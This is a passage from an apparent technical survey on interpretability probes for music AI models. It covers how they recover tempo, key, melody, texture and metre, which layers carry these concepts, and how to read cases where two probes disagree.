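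Results on synthetic clips carry over only partly to real music. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on MusicBench, a collection of real recordings, it identified 75.3 per cent of notes and 67.5 per cent of keys. For tempo, its normalised squared error was 0.862, where always guessing the mean would give about 1. This corresponds to an *R*² of roughly 0.14, compared with 0.985 on the synthetic clicks. If the synthetic probe relied on the density of clicks, we would expect such a large drop, because a slow song can have busy drums and a fast one can have long notes. But the data sets differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

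MusicGen's activations can contain beat information even when a probe on their averages predicts tempo poorly. Fang, Wang and Fujinaga (2026), in *Can Music Generation Models Tap Along?*, kept the activations in order. They fed songs to a frozen MusicGen and trained an adapter that passed its activations to a second frozen MusicGen, which generated a drum track to go with each song. A small beat tracker then located the beats in the drum track. On 999 songs not used in training, the system's F-measure was about 0.85, close to that of the best conventional beat trackers. The F-measure combines the share of real beats found with the share of detected beats that are real. Most errors were in metrical level or phase, such as tapping at half the speed or between the beats.

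As a baseline, Fang and colleagues used an encoder trained from scratch in place of the MusicGen that processes the song, and the score fell by only 0.064. The pretrained activations clearly help, but the adapter has over ten million trainable parameters and could detect most of the beats without those activations.

Several studies have tested key detection on the same collection of electronic dance tracks, so their scores are roughly comparable. Zhou, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models*, report 63.3 for MusicFM and 66.9 for MuQ, two models that learn, like MERT, by filling in masked stretches of sound. Their baseline of handcrafted features scores 15.0, the same as always answering "F minor", even though it includes chroma, which alone gave Castellon and colleagues 56.5. The baseline probe probably failed to learn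 from the features, and the models' true advantage is likely to be closer to 10 points than to the reported gap of about 50.

All of these are audio models. There is less evidence about symbolic models, and it comes mainly from the key and mode probes that Silberschein and colleagues trained on Aria.

### Where in the network the concepts peak

Early studies seemed to conflict on which layers to probe. Castellon and colleagues found that average performance peaked in the middle of Jukebox. Wei and colleagues found that deeper layers of Jukebox and MusicGen generally did better, with a slight decline near the end. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Only one of the four tasks in the first study, key detection, depended mainly on pitch, compared with five of the seven concepts in the second.

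The most extensive comparison so far supports this reading. Kanatas and colleagues, in August 2026, tested 12 models on 15 tasks, with an MLP probe of 512 hidden units for all but one of them. The tonal tasks were pitch, key and chord recognition, and the rhythmic ones were tracking beats and downbeats (the first beats of bars). The rest included instruments, genre, emotion and song structure. The order of the peaks depended on how the model had been trained:

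- In five masked encoders, including MERT, MusicFM and MuQ, tonal tasks peaked first, at about 30 per cent of the network's depth. Tasks like genre and emotion followed at about 53 per cent, and rhythm at about 64 per cent.
- In five autoregressive models, which predict the next token, most non-tonal tasks peaked together in a band of middle layers, and this band tended to narrow as the models got larger. Tonal tasks moved to the deepest layers. These models were three sizes of MusicGen and two of YuE, a song generator.
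- In two contrastive models, which learn to match related inputs, tonal tasks peaked earlier and the others near the end.

In a masked encoder with 24 layers, such as the larger MERT, the tonal peak would fall at about layer 7 and the rhythmic peak at about layer 15. In Zhou and colleagues' results for two 12-layer models, MusicFM and MuQ, the tonal tasks also differed, with pitch peaking earlier than key. Probes for the pitch of single notes did best at layer 1 in MusicFM and layer 2 in MuQ, and probes for key did best at layer 3 in MusicFM and layer 5 in MuQ.

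The networks' different inputs probably explain part of this. MusicFM and MuQ start from a spectrum in which pitch is already fairly visible, so a few layers may be enough to extract it. Finding the beat requires comparing sounds at different times, which takes more layers of attention. MusicGen starts from codec codes, where tonal information is much harder to read, so its transformer has to extract this information first. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a probe identified 90 per cent of scales from a spectrum but only 38 per cent from the codec.

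The training goal may matter too. The last layers of an autoregressive model prepare its prediction of the next code, which depends on which pitches are likely to sound. But this can't be the whole explanation, because masked encoders also predict codes derived from the sound, and their tonal peak comes early. Kanatas and colleagues point out that training goal, data, architecture and size all vary together across existing models, so separating the causes would require training new models under controlled conditions.

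They also found signs that tonal information is organised differently from other information. Several measures that need no labels, such as the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy, were good predictors of which layers would do well on non-tonal tasks, but all of them failed for key and chords. A measure of whether transposing a clip changes the activations predictably did work, with an average correlation of 0.80 with tonal performance across layers.

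The depth figures are averages over groups of models. Kanatas and colleagues call the ordering coarse and fragile, and it does not identify the best layer for a given model and task. Concepts in the same group can also behave differently. Kanatas and colleagues cite earlier work on MERT and MusicGen in which chord root became easier to recover with depth than chord quality did. The best layer for probing a concept is not necessarily where the concept is stored. For beat tracking and chord recognition, a probe that combined all the layers beat the best single layer by 2.7 to 4.4 points on average, so the relevant information seems to be spread over many layers.

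This means that comparing two probes at the same layer can favor one of them. Probing every task at the middle layer, instead of at the best layer for each task, lowered scores by an average of 1.0 percentage point for masked encoders and 3.4 points for autoregressive models. A probe for musical key on MusicGen's middle layer may therefore be less reliable than a beat probe on the same layer, even though both use the same vector.

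### Older models and newer ones

By December 2026, Jukebox is six years old and MusicGen three. The newest generator in Kanatas and colleagues' comparison, YuE, dates from 2025. *MusicLayout* (2026) still compares the large MusicGen with two newer systems, Stable Audio 3 and ACE-Step 1.5. The newer systems generate a piece of the requested length all at once, while MusicGen builds it in windows, each continuing from the last ten seconds and adding at most twenty.

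Many generators now use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it over a series of steps. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes systems, including ACE-Step 1.5, in which a language model organises the music and a diffusion transformer renders the sound. To probe such a system, researchers would have to choose a component and, in the diffusion transformer, a denoising step as well as a layer. The depth figures for MusicGen offer little guidance on which component or denoising step to choose.

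Only a few results come close to filling this gap. In *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes*, Ye, Zheng and Zang (2026) trained a small convolutional probe on the compressed audio that the diffusion transformer in Stable Audio Open (2024) works on. From piano recordings, the probe predicted which of the 12 pitch classes were sounding at each moment, with an F-measure of 0.66. Scores for individual pitch classes ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, and adding a lot of noise to the input lowered the overall score only to 0.58. Because the probe did not use the activations of the transformer's layers, its result is more comparable to Wei and colleagues' codec baseline than to their MusicGen scores.

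In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) studied the transformers of Stable Audio Open and the original ACE-Step using activation patching rather than probes. Activation patching replaces activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes. They swapped the signals derived from prompts such as "slow" and "fast", and found that two or three of the layers that take in the prompt had most of the influence on tempo, mood, instruments and genre. This shows where the prompt acts on the music, but a probe might decode tempo best from different layers. No study seems to have probed the transformer layers of ACE-Step 1.5, Stable Audio 3 or StepAudio 3 Music for metre, key or chords.

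## What do probes find about melody and texture?

Melody and texture are harder to probe than tempo because they depend on how notes relate to one another. In Wei and colleagues' synthetic clips, click density may be enough to estimate the tempo, but texture has no similarly simple cue. If we delete the left hand of the constructed passage, every note in the right hand keeps its pitch, onset and duration, but the texture changes from homophony to monophony. A probe on a single note's activation can detect the note's role only to the extent that attention has already brought in information about the other notes, or that the role can be guessed from the note alone.

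The labels are also harder to obtain. A program can generate clicks at a known tempo, but a person has to decide which notes of a piano piece are the melody, and experts don't always agree.

### Labelling the texture of a bar

In *A Dataset of Symbolic Texture Annotations in Mozart Piano Sonatas*, Couturier, Bigo and Levé (2022) labelled the texture of all 1,164 bars in nine movements from the sonatas K. 279, K. 280 and K. 283. Their notation gives more detail than a single word like "homophony". Each label lists the bar's layers from highest to lowest. Capital letters give a layer's function: M for melodic, H for harmonic and S for static, such as a held note or a repeating figure. The number after them is the number of voices in the layer. Lowercase letters add details, such as "p" for voices in parallel motion, "h" for a shared rhythm and "r" for repeated notes. For example, M2p/HS3hr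 is a melody in two parallel voices over repeated three-note chords.

Bar 6 of the first movement of K. 279 has the label M1/HS1(S1/M1):

| Part of the label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M1 | A melody in one voice |
| / | A new layer begins, lower down |
| HS1 | One voice that fills in the harmony with a repeating figure |
| (S1/M1) | This voice divides into a pitch that keeps returning and a line that moves |

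The lower layer is an Alberti bass, which plays the notes of a chord in the order low, high, middle, high. Only one note sounds at a time, so it counts as one voice, although a listener can hear two strands in it.

In this notation, the constructed passage could be M1/HS1, a tune over a repeating broken chord, or M1/M1, two melodies. Both labels have two layers and two voices. Couturier and colleagues also plot the number of layers against the number of voices, and identify polyphony with the diagonal, where every voice is its own layer. But a melody with a single-voice accompaniment also lies on the diagonal, so these counts can't separate accompanied melody from two-part counterpoint. Only the function letters distinguish the two, and they are the more subjective part of the label.

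Couturier and colleagues then trained logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, to predict parts of the labels. Its input was 62 measurements of the score, such as the number of notes that sound together, and not the activations of any network. They tested it on movements it had not been trained on, using F1, the same measure as the F-measure for beats in the previous section:

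| Element | Classifier | Always answering "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Melodic layer | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| Harmonic layer | 0.744 | 0.799 |
| Static layer | 0.616 | 0.599 |
| Shared rhythm | 0.673 | 0.453 |
| Sustained notes | 0.669 | 0.193 |

Always answering that a bar contains a melodic layer scores higher than the classifier, because 94.6 per cent of the bars do, although the researchers describe melody as very well detected. The classifier is useful for detecting shared rhythm and sustained notes, which are fairly visible in the notation. For the three functions, it is worse than a constant answer or barely better. A probe on a transformer would have to beat both the classifier and the constant answer before we could learn much about the transformer from its score.

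### Which notes are the melody?

The best evidence about melody comes from a family of transformers that analyse piano music. Chou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *MidiBERT-Piano*, masked some of the notes in 4,166 pieces and trained a 12-layer network to fill them in. They then turned to POP909, a collection of piano covers of pop songs in which every note is labelled as melody, bridge (a secondary melody) or accompaniment. Their classifiers reached the following accuracies:

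| Network and training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the labels alone | 83.38 |
| Recurrent network trained on the labels alone | 88.66 |
| Pretrained transformer, frozen, with a small trained classifier | 92.50 |
| Pretrained transformer, fine-tuned together with the classifier | 96.37 |

Only the 92.50 per cent is a probing result. The 96.37 per cent comes from fine-tuning, which trains the transformer itself on the melody labels and so changes its activations. That result shows that pretraining is a good starting point for learning to find melodies, but not that the pretrained network already distinguished them this well.

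The small classifier is an MLP probe that receives the vector of one note at a time. It can't compare notes by itself, so any information it uses about the surrounding notes must come from the transformer. This makes the result more informative than an MLP score on an average over the whole clip. But the probe may succeed partly from information about the note alone, because high notes are more likely to be melody. A probe on each note's own pitch, duration and position in the bar would show how much the transformer adds, but Chou and colleagues did not report one.

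A simple rule that always takes the highest note as the melody was right for 78.54 per cent of notes when bridge and accompaniment were merged into one class, against 97.09 per cent for the fine-tuned transformer. In the plotted example, the rule marks a melody throughout the song, including places where there is none. Pitch height is a useful clue, but it is not enough to identify the melody.

In *Improving BERT for Symbolic Music Understanding Using Token Denoising and Pianoroll Prediction*, Wang and Su (2025) built a benchmark of 12 tasks and a newer model of the same type, M2BERT. It scored 98.6 per cent on the melody task, compared with 96.4 for MidiBERT. Giving a version of M2BERT 2,048 notes of context instead of 512 raised its accuracy from 97.6 to 98.5 per cent, which fits the idea that a note's role depends partly on music some distance away. All of these scores come from fine-tuning,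 as do those for *PianoBART* (2024), another pretrained model tested on POP909. Wang and Su note that their tasks would allow linear probing, but they report no probing results.

These results also depend on how melody is defined. Wang and Su describe the three classes in POP909 as vocal melody, instrumental melody and accompaniment, so "melody" here roughly means the tune that the singer would sing. In the two-class version, an instrumental solo counts as non-melody, although it would pass the recorder test of Miller and colleagues. The results also may not apply to music generators, because MidiBERT and M2BERT have access to later notes. A generator like Aria has to process an opening note without information about whether a higher line will enter above it. No study seems to have trained a probe to label melody notes in a frozen music generator.

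### Texture in transformers

There is even less evidence about texture. One of Wang and Su's 12 tasks comes close to testing it. In this task, a model labels the role of each instrument in each bar of symphonies by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven. The roles are melody, rhythm and harmony, and an instrument can have more than one, which gives seven possible combinations. MidiBERT was right in 69.4 per cent of cases, the best version of M2BERT in 72.5 per cent and the best earlier system in 69.5 per cent.

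M2BERT's gain came partly from an extra training task, in which the model had to predict, from each note, all the pitches in that note's bar. Adding this task raised the texture score from 70.7 to 72.5 per cent but left the melody score practically unchanged. Predicting which notes occur together plausibly helps a network represent texture. But the difference is small, and these scores also come from fine-tuning, so they do not show what the frozen activations contained.

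Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *MuseTok*, compared textures without training a classifier. MuseTok is a transformer that compresses each bar of piano music into a short series of codes. They sorted their music into monophonic, chorale and polyphonic pieces, and found that the 50 most frequent codes for each group were largely different. This was true at every position in the series, whereas the code in the first position hardly varied with time signature.

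The network clearly responds to some difference between the groups, but that difference may not be texture as a music scholar would define it. Much of the collection outside the monophonic and chorale groups seems to be pop piano music, which most textbooks would call homophonic. "Polyphonic" here apparently just means that many notes sound at once, less regularly than in a chorale. The groups also come from different collections and contain different numbers of notes, and either difference could change which codes are frequent.

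MuseTok did much worse at identifying melody notes. A classifier using its codes was right 81.92 per cent of the time on POP909, compared with 89.98 per cent for a recurrent network trained directly on the notes. For chords, the same codes did better than a recurrent network, at 49.87 per cent against 38.03 per cent. A representation can therefore differ between broad kinds of texture and still be a poor guide to which notes belong to the melody.

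Researchers have trained linear probes on frozen symbolic transformers, but for other concepts. In *Systematic Analysis of Music Representations from BERT*, Han, Ihm and Lim (2023) trained a 12-layer model on nearly ten million single bars and probed every layer. Their labels were chords, instruments, tempo, average loudness, average note length and the "groove pattern", which marks the positions in the bar where any note starts. A program can calculate all of these from the notes. None of these labels identifies the melody, since two instruments could swap tune and accompaniment without changing the groove pattern or the list of instruments.

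Han and colleagues also show that probing a single layer can mislead. Their tempo probe was right 93.3 per cent of the time at the first layer and 8.3 per cent at the last. The model's input includes the tempo as a token, so the early probe probably just recovers that token, and the later layers no longer keep the tempo in a form a linear probe can use. The input has no equivalent token for a texture probe to recover.

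Attention weights might be a better place to look for texture than activations, because each weight describes a relation between two positions. In *What Musical Knowledge Does Self-Attention Learn?*, Keller, Loiseau and Bigo (2021) trained a Music Transformer on piano performances, averaged the four attention matrices of its last layer and gave the result to a logistic regression. In one experiment, the classifier predicted which of two composers wrote a passage. It did better on longer passages, and broadly better on composers born further apart in time, such as Bach and Chopin, than on pairs such as Haydn and Mozart.

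In the other experiment, the probe had to detect cadences, the formulas that close a phrase, in 24 Bach fugues. Its F1 was 0.458, against 0.315 for random answers. But a third of the passages contained a cadence, so always answering "cadence" would score 0.5 if the F1 is for the cadence class, as the random score suggests. The result is therefore weak evidence that these attention weights encode cadences.

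Keller and colleagues also found that the averaged attention rarely extended more than five tokens in either direction. In that model's format, a note takes at least two tokens, plus others for waiting and loudness, so five tokens cover only a few notes. That span seems too short to relate a melody to its accompaniment, although averaging the four matrices could have hidden one that does.

No published study seems to have trained a probe on a frozen transformer to distinguish accompanied melody from counterpoint. Yao and Feng (2026), in *ARIMA*, evaluated MidiBERT, PianoBART, M2BERT and Aria on nine tasks, most of them with MLP probes on frozen activations. The tasks include composer, performer, emotion, key and difficulty, but not melody or texture. Silberschein and colleagues (October 2026) survey earlier studies, which cover genre, key, chords, instruments, tempo, timbre, mood and composer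 style.

### A texture probe on a convolutional network

In the closest published experiment, Foscarin and colleagues probed a composer classifier for contrapuntal texture. Their network is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network originally designed for images, with no tokens or attention. Its input is a grid of 88 piano keys by 400 time steps, covering 20 seconds. It was trained to choose between 13 composers and reached 93 per cent accuracy.

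Besides the sets for Alberti bass and contrapuntal texture, the researchers assembled 30 excerpts of difficult-to-play music by several composers, using a publisher's difficulty ratings. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for that concept's excerpts from its activations for random excerpts. The classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate for all three concepts, and usually 100 per cent accurate.

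This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the activations have far more entries than there are excerpts. The paper doesn't report whether the accuracy was measured on excerpts held out from training, and it includes no control task.

Foscarin and colleagues then asked whether the network's choice of composer is sensitive to each concept. They split the network at the layer they probed. Let *f*(*x*) be the activation for an excerpt *x*, and let *g*ₒ be the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for composer *o*. If *v* is the CAV, the sensitivity is

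*S*(*x*) = ∇*g*ₒ(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*g*ₒ lists how quickly the composer's score rises as each entry of the activation increases. Suppose that the gradient for Mozart is (2, −1) and the CAV for Alberti bass is (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in the Alberti direction makes the network favour Mozart a little more. The TCAV score (short for testing with concept activation vectors) is the share of a composer's excerpts for which this number is positive:

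TCAV = (excerpts by *o* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all excerpts by *o*)

A score of 0.7 means the concept direction raises the composer's score in 70 per cent of the excerpts. It doesn't measure the size of the increases, because it depends only on the sign of *S*.

The researchers repeated this with ten sets of random excerpts. The table shows the direction of every result that was statistically significant, with a plus for an average above 0.5 and a minus for one below:

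| Composer | Alberti bass | Difficult to play | Contrapuntal texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | + | − | + |
| Scarlatti | | | |
| Haydn | + | − | |
| Mozart | + | − | + |
| Beethoven | + | | |
| Schubert | | | − |
| Chopin | − | | − |
| Schumann | | + | |
| Liszt | − | + | − |
| Brahms | + | | |
| Debussy | − | | − |
| Scriabin | − | + | |
| Rachmaninoff | − | + | |

Many of these results are what a musician would expect. Alberti bass counts towards Haydn and Mozart, difficulty towards Liszt and Rachmaninoff, and counterpoint towards Bach. Chance is a poor explanation for the results, since 23 of the 39 tests were significant and chance alone would produce about 0.15 at the significance threshold of 0.05 divided by 13. But all ten runs used the same 30 positive examples for each concept, so the significance test can't detect a bias in those examples.

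The choice of layer also limits what the scores mean. Foscarin and colleagues report results for the penultimate layer. A standard ResNet-50 ends by averaging over positions and taking one weighted sum for each class. If the probed layer is immediately before the averaging, the gradient is the same for every excerpt, so each run gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. The score then shows only whether the concept's direction roughly agrees with the composer's weights, not how the network treats individual passages.

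The same paper also looked for concepts without choosing them in advance, by breaking the activations down into a few recurring patterns. For a pair of composers, three to five patterns were enough to reproduce the network's decisions as closely as the method allowed. One pattern that favoured Chopin over Bach consisted of fast runs in parallel or broken thirds, sixths and octaves, a kind of texture that has no standard name. Other patterns were hard to name at all, and the researchers warn that one pattern may combine two musical concepts or capture only part of one.

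### Counterpoint or Bach?

A probe trained on Bach fugues is especially likely to detect Bach's style if the network is a composer classifier. Such a network is trained to separate Bach from the other composers, which affects its last layers most. A linear probe trained to separate Bach fugues from mostly non-Bach excerpts can reuse this distinction. The probe would then be highly accurate, and Bach's music would score higher along its direction, even if the network did not represent counterpoint.

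The rest of the contrapuntal column doesn't settle the question. The pluses for Bach and Mozart and the minuses for Schubert, Chopin, Liszt and Debussy would fit a probe for counterpoint, but also one for older music in general. The lack of a significant result for Scarlatti, who was born in the same year as Bach, counts against the second reading. A better test would compare the probe's responses to the fugue in Beethoven's piano sonata Op. 110 and to Bach's Prelude in C major from the first book of *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, which consists almost entirely of broken chords. A counterpoint probe should respond only to the fugue, and a Bach probe only to the prelude. Nobody seems to have run this test.

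The Alberti examples are new compositions with varied keys, tempos and right-hand parts, so the probe can't simply be detecting a famous composer. But it could have used their simple harmony, or even the manner of playing, since they all come from one pianist. The plus for Bach is suspicious because the pattern only became common after Bach's time, although Foscarin and colleagues point out that similar figures occur in Bach and Brahms. Of the three sets, the difficult excerpts are the least likely to have led the probe to detect a single composer, because several composers wrote them.

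Using a transformer would not remove the confusion between counterpoint and Bach, because composers are easy to decode from them too. In *Composer Vector*, Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on NotaGen, a transformer that generates scores in ABC notation. A probe at the last layer identified a piece's composer with 94 per cent accuracy. Bach's pieces formed one of the most compact and clearly separated groups in the activations. Yao and Feng's probes for 21 composers had an average F1 of 82 per cent on MidiBERT and 90 per cent on M2BERT, the models that did well at labelling melody. None of these networks had been trained mainly to recognise composers. A texture probe trained on Bach fugues could therefore succeed on any of them by detecting Bach rather than counterpoint.

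The Mozart labels could avoid this problem. All 1,164 bars come from three sonatas that Mozart wrote within a few months, so a probe trained on them could not succeed by recognising the composer. The texture also often changes from one bar to the next. The probe would need bars with two melodic layers as well as bars with melody and accompaniment. The set has both, since 20.2 per cent of its labels contain only melodic layers, though some of these are a single line and would have to be left out. The probe could still use tempo as a shortcut, because harmonic layers appear in 84.4 per cent of bars in the slow movements but only 58.2 per cent in the others. Researchers would therefore have to compare textures within the same movement.

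## When do two readings of the same passage contradict each other?

Two readings contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same passage, given what the labels mean. Many pairs that sound contradictory are in fact compatible. The constructed passage, with its long notes in the right hand and steady eighth notes in the left, can illustrate four situations. The readings are invented:

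| Two readings | Can both be right? |
|---|---|
| "Slow melody" and "busy rhythm" | Yes, because they describe different things. |
| Key "C major" and mode "minor" | No, because C major is a major key by definition. |
| "C major" from one key probe, "A minor" from another | No, if the passage has a single correct key. |
| Metre "3/4" and metre "6/8" | A musician could defend either, though not for the same hearing of the bar. |

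### Readings of different things

Suppose the right hand plays two notes in three seconds while the left hand plays twelve. A probe for the pace of the melody could output "slow" and a probe for note density could output "busy", and both would be right.

Readings can also be compatible because they cover different spans of time. A piece in C major can contain a bar of A minor harmony, so a chord probe and a key probe may correctly output different names. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, the most salient local concept for key is the subdominant. The subdominant of C major is F, so a reading of F at one moment can support a reading of C major for the whole clip.

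### Labels linked by definition

Every key label includes a mode, so if a key probe outputs "C major" and a mode probe outputs "minor" for the same bar, at least one of them is wrong. Metre and tempo can be linked too. In the constructed passage, the readings "6/8" and "120 beats a minute" are each defensible on their own, but they contradict each other because the tempo is 120 only if the metre is 3/4.

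*From Prediction to Collaboration* (Karystinaios, Hentschel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts about 20 labels for every note of a score, including the local key and the root and quality of the chord. The system is more elaborate than a set of probes because it has a trained graph network between its classifiers and the frozen activations of MusicBERT, a symbolic transformer. Many of the labels overlap, and the researchers note that related predictions can contradict each other. In their example, a user selects one of the system's three most likely chord labels for a bar, and three of the system's other predictions conflict with that choice. The researchers don't report how often such conflicts occur.

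One method for removing the contradictions searched for the most probable sequence of chords while checking that each combination of labels was legal. It lowered the accuracy of the complete chord labels by 3.4 percentage points, and a redesigned version lowered it by 11.5. Consistent labels are evidently not always more accurate, because a program can remove a contradiction by changing the label that was right.

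### How often must linked readings clash?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often two music probes disagree about the same passages. Silberschein and colleagues trained mode and key probes on the same bars of Bach, but they report the two accuracies separately and don't count the bars where the readings clash. The error rates alone still put limits on how often that could happen.

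Let *e*₁ be the share of passages for which the mode probe is wrong, *e*₂ the share for which the key reading implies the wrong mode, and *b* the share for which both are wrong. There are only two modes, so two wrong readings give the same wrong answer and agree. The readings clash when exactly one is wrong:

*d* = (*e*₁ − *b*) + (*e*₂ − *b*) = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*

The overlap *b* can't be larger than the smaller error rate, and it can be zero as long as *e*₁ + *e*₂ is at most 1. The clash rate *d* therefore lies between these limits:

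|*e*₁ − *e*₂| ≤ *d* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

If the errors are independent, *b* is *e*₁*e*₂, and the clash rate is *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁*e*₂.

For Aria, the mode probe's best accuracy of 82.1 per cent gives *e*₁ = 0.179. Nobody has published *e*₂. The key probe is wrong about 34.5 per cent of the time at its best layer, but some of those errors, such as G major for C major, leave the mode right. Most of them confuse relative keys, which do differ in mode, so *e*₂ probably lies between about 0.17 and 0.345. The table assumes 0.25 and shows what would happen in 1,000 passages:

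| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Clash | Agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 179 | 71 | 929 | 19% |
| Independent errors | 45 | 339 | 661 | 7% |
| None | 0 | 429 | 571 | 0% |

In the first row, the probes agree on 929 passages because both are right about 750 and both are wrong about 179.

The probes could clash on anywhere from 7 to 43 per cent of passages, and would clash on 34 per cent if their errors were independent. Measuring the clash rate *d* would give the share of passages that both probes get wrong, *b* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *d*)/2. If they clashed on 20 per cent of passages, both would be wrong on about 11 per cent. With independent errors, the mode probe, which is the more accurate of the two, would be right in only 205 of the 339 clashes, or 60 per cent.

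The two probes' errors are probably not independent, because a bar with unclear harmony is difficult for both. Results from Karystinaios and colleagues support this. A complete chord label from their system is right only if the local key, scale degree, quality and inversion (which chord note is lowest) are all right. On one test set, the system's accuracies for these four parts were 84.6, 73.2, 81.5 and 79.9 per cent. If the errors were independent, all four would be right about 40 per cent of the time, but the system scored 57.6 per cent. On a second test set, independent errors would give 41 per cent, and the system scored 57.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because complete labels were scored slightly differently from the parts, but the errors do seem to cluster on the same notes.

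We therefore expect mode and key readings on Aria to contradict each other less than 34 per cent of the time. The clustering may be weaker on Aria, though, because its two probes work best at different layers, whereas Karystinaios and colleagues trained their classifiers together on a shared network.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

If the error rates stay the same, two readings that disagree less often are wrong together more often. At the lowest possible disagreement rate in the table, almost a fifth of the agreements are wrong. A low disagreement rate is therefore reassuring only if other evidence, such as a labelled test set, shows that the error rates are low too.

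When there are more than two labels, two probes can both be wrong and still disagree, so their agreement is stronger evidence if their errors are random than if they tend to make the same ones. Language models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. These percentages come from complete models answering questions, so they don't carry over to music probes. But two probes on one music model have even more in common, since they share its activations and often their training labels.

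Disagreement between beat trackers is still useful for finding difficult music. *The SMC Blind Spot* (Ahn, Hwang and Jung, 2026) analyses a test collection whose compilers ran several trackers on 678 excerpts and kept the 270 with the lowest agreement as candidates. In the final collection, a newer tracker, Beat This, scored an F-measure of 0.609 on the hard excerpts and 0.819 on a small control group where the older trackers had agreed.

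Beat This's confidence was a poor guide to which beats were right. On 11 excerpts where it failed completely, its highest output was 0.931, hardly below the 0.998 on excerpts it handled well, but its average output at the true beats fell from 0.915 to 0.284. The tracker was responding strongly to real events that were not beats, such as the attacks of piano notes. A second tracker also had difficulty with these 11 excerpts.

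### Two probes for one concept

Two probes for musical key can disagree because they use different layers, training data, lengths of music or random seeds. If the passage has one correct key and the probes predict different keys, at least one is wrong. Two probes with the same error rate ε can disagree at any rate from 0 to 2ε.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same images with different random seeds. Each pair disagreed about as often as a single classifier was wrong, with the error rate typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of training runs is calibrated, meaning that the share of runs voting for a label matches how often that label is right.

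Counting how often two probes trained from different seeds disagree would be a convenient way to estimate their error on unlabelled music, but it should fail for many linear probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so two fully trained probes end up almost identical whatever their seeds. They would agree nearly everywhere, even if both were wrong a third of the time. MLP probes can reach different solutions from different seeds, so the method is more likely to work for them, although nobody seems to have tested it on music.

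Changing the training examples can affect even a linear probe. Wenkmann and Garreau found that TCAV scores, which measure how often a concept direction raises a class score, kept varying between fits even with many random examples. They attribute this to borderline images, for which a slight change in the direction can reverse the result. A passage as ambiguous as the constructed one would probably be a borderline case for a key probe. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the TCAV score of the same concept can also be inconsistent across layers, for image classes such as "car wheel" and "lionfish".

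Sometimes the conflict is only in how researchers describe their results. *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov et al., 2022) compares two studies that probed text models for sentence length. One reported accuracies of 69.5 to 96.2 per cent and concluded only that the lower layers represent length to some extent. The other reported 38 to 51 per cent and called the performance "solid". The studies used different models, so their numbers don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the conclusions would think the second study had found the higher accuracies.

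### When the music supports both readings

The constructed passage has no stresses, so if one probe outputs 3/4 and another outputs 6/8, both readings may be valid. Romero-Naranjo (2026), in *Body percussion and the biomechanical calibration of musical meter*, reviews experiments in which someone bounced listeners on every second or every third beat while an unaccented rhythm played. The listeners later heard the same rhythm in twos or in threes, depending on how they had been bounced. In such cases the sound alone does not determine the metre, so no probe could recover a single correct answer from a model that received only the sound.

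Some music contains both groupings at once. When three even beats are played against four, a listener can hear either layer as the metre and the other as working against it. *Musical interaction is influenced by underlying predictive models and musical expertise* compares this to Rubin's vase, the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Karystinaios and colleagues point out that analysts of harmony may also legitimately choose different chord roots or place key changes at different points.

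A passage can also change metre. Leonard Bernstein's song "America", for example, alternates between groups of three and groups of two, like a bar of 6/8 followed by a bar of 3/4. Two probes that receive different bars can then give different readings and both be right, even though neither bar is ambiguous.

For an ambiguous passage, the probability is more informative than the label. If similar passages in the training data have each label equally often, a well-trained probe should output about 0.5. Two probes that output 0.52 and 0.48 for 6/8 give opposite labels, even though their probabilities are close. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 are harder to explain by ambiguity.

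The nearest measured comparison in music again comes from beat trackers. *GlobalTap* (Botticelli-Wells, Anglada-Tort and colleagues, 2026) ran two trackers, madmom and Beat This, on 198 excerpts of popular music from around the world. The trackers' beats agreed with an average F-measure of 0.875, but this average doesn't show how many excerpts they disagreed on. An excerpt scores about 0.67 if one tracker taps twice as fast as the other, and 0 if one taps between the other's beats. The average could therefore come from double-speed tapping on three-eighths of the excerpts, offbeat tapping on one-eighth, or small differences everywhere.

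The researchers also scored each tracker against beats derived from hundreds of people tapping along. When only the crowd's beat counted as correct, madmom scored 0.807 and Beat This 0.636. When beats at double speed, at half speed or on the offbeat also counted, madmom scored 0.956 and Beat This 0.935. Most of the gap between the trackers therefore came from which pulse each one followed. A count of conflicts between metre probes would similarly depend on whether 3/4 and 6/8 counted as a conflict.

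### Scores on different scales

A probe is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the passages to which it gives a probability of 0.7 have the label. A probe can rank passages well and still be badly calibrated. In the linear probe example from the second section, a score of 0.6 gave a probability of 0.65. Doubling the weights and the constant would not change any label or the order of the passages, but it would raise the score to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77. The size of the weights depends partly on the penalty used in training, so 0.77 from one probe is not necessarily stronger evidence than 0.65 from another.

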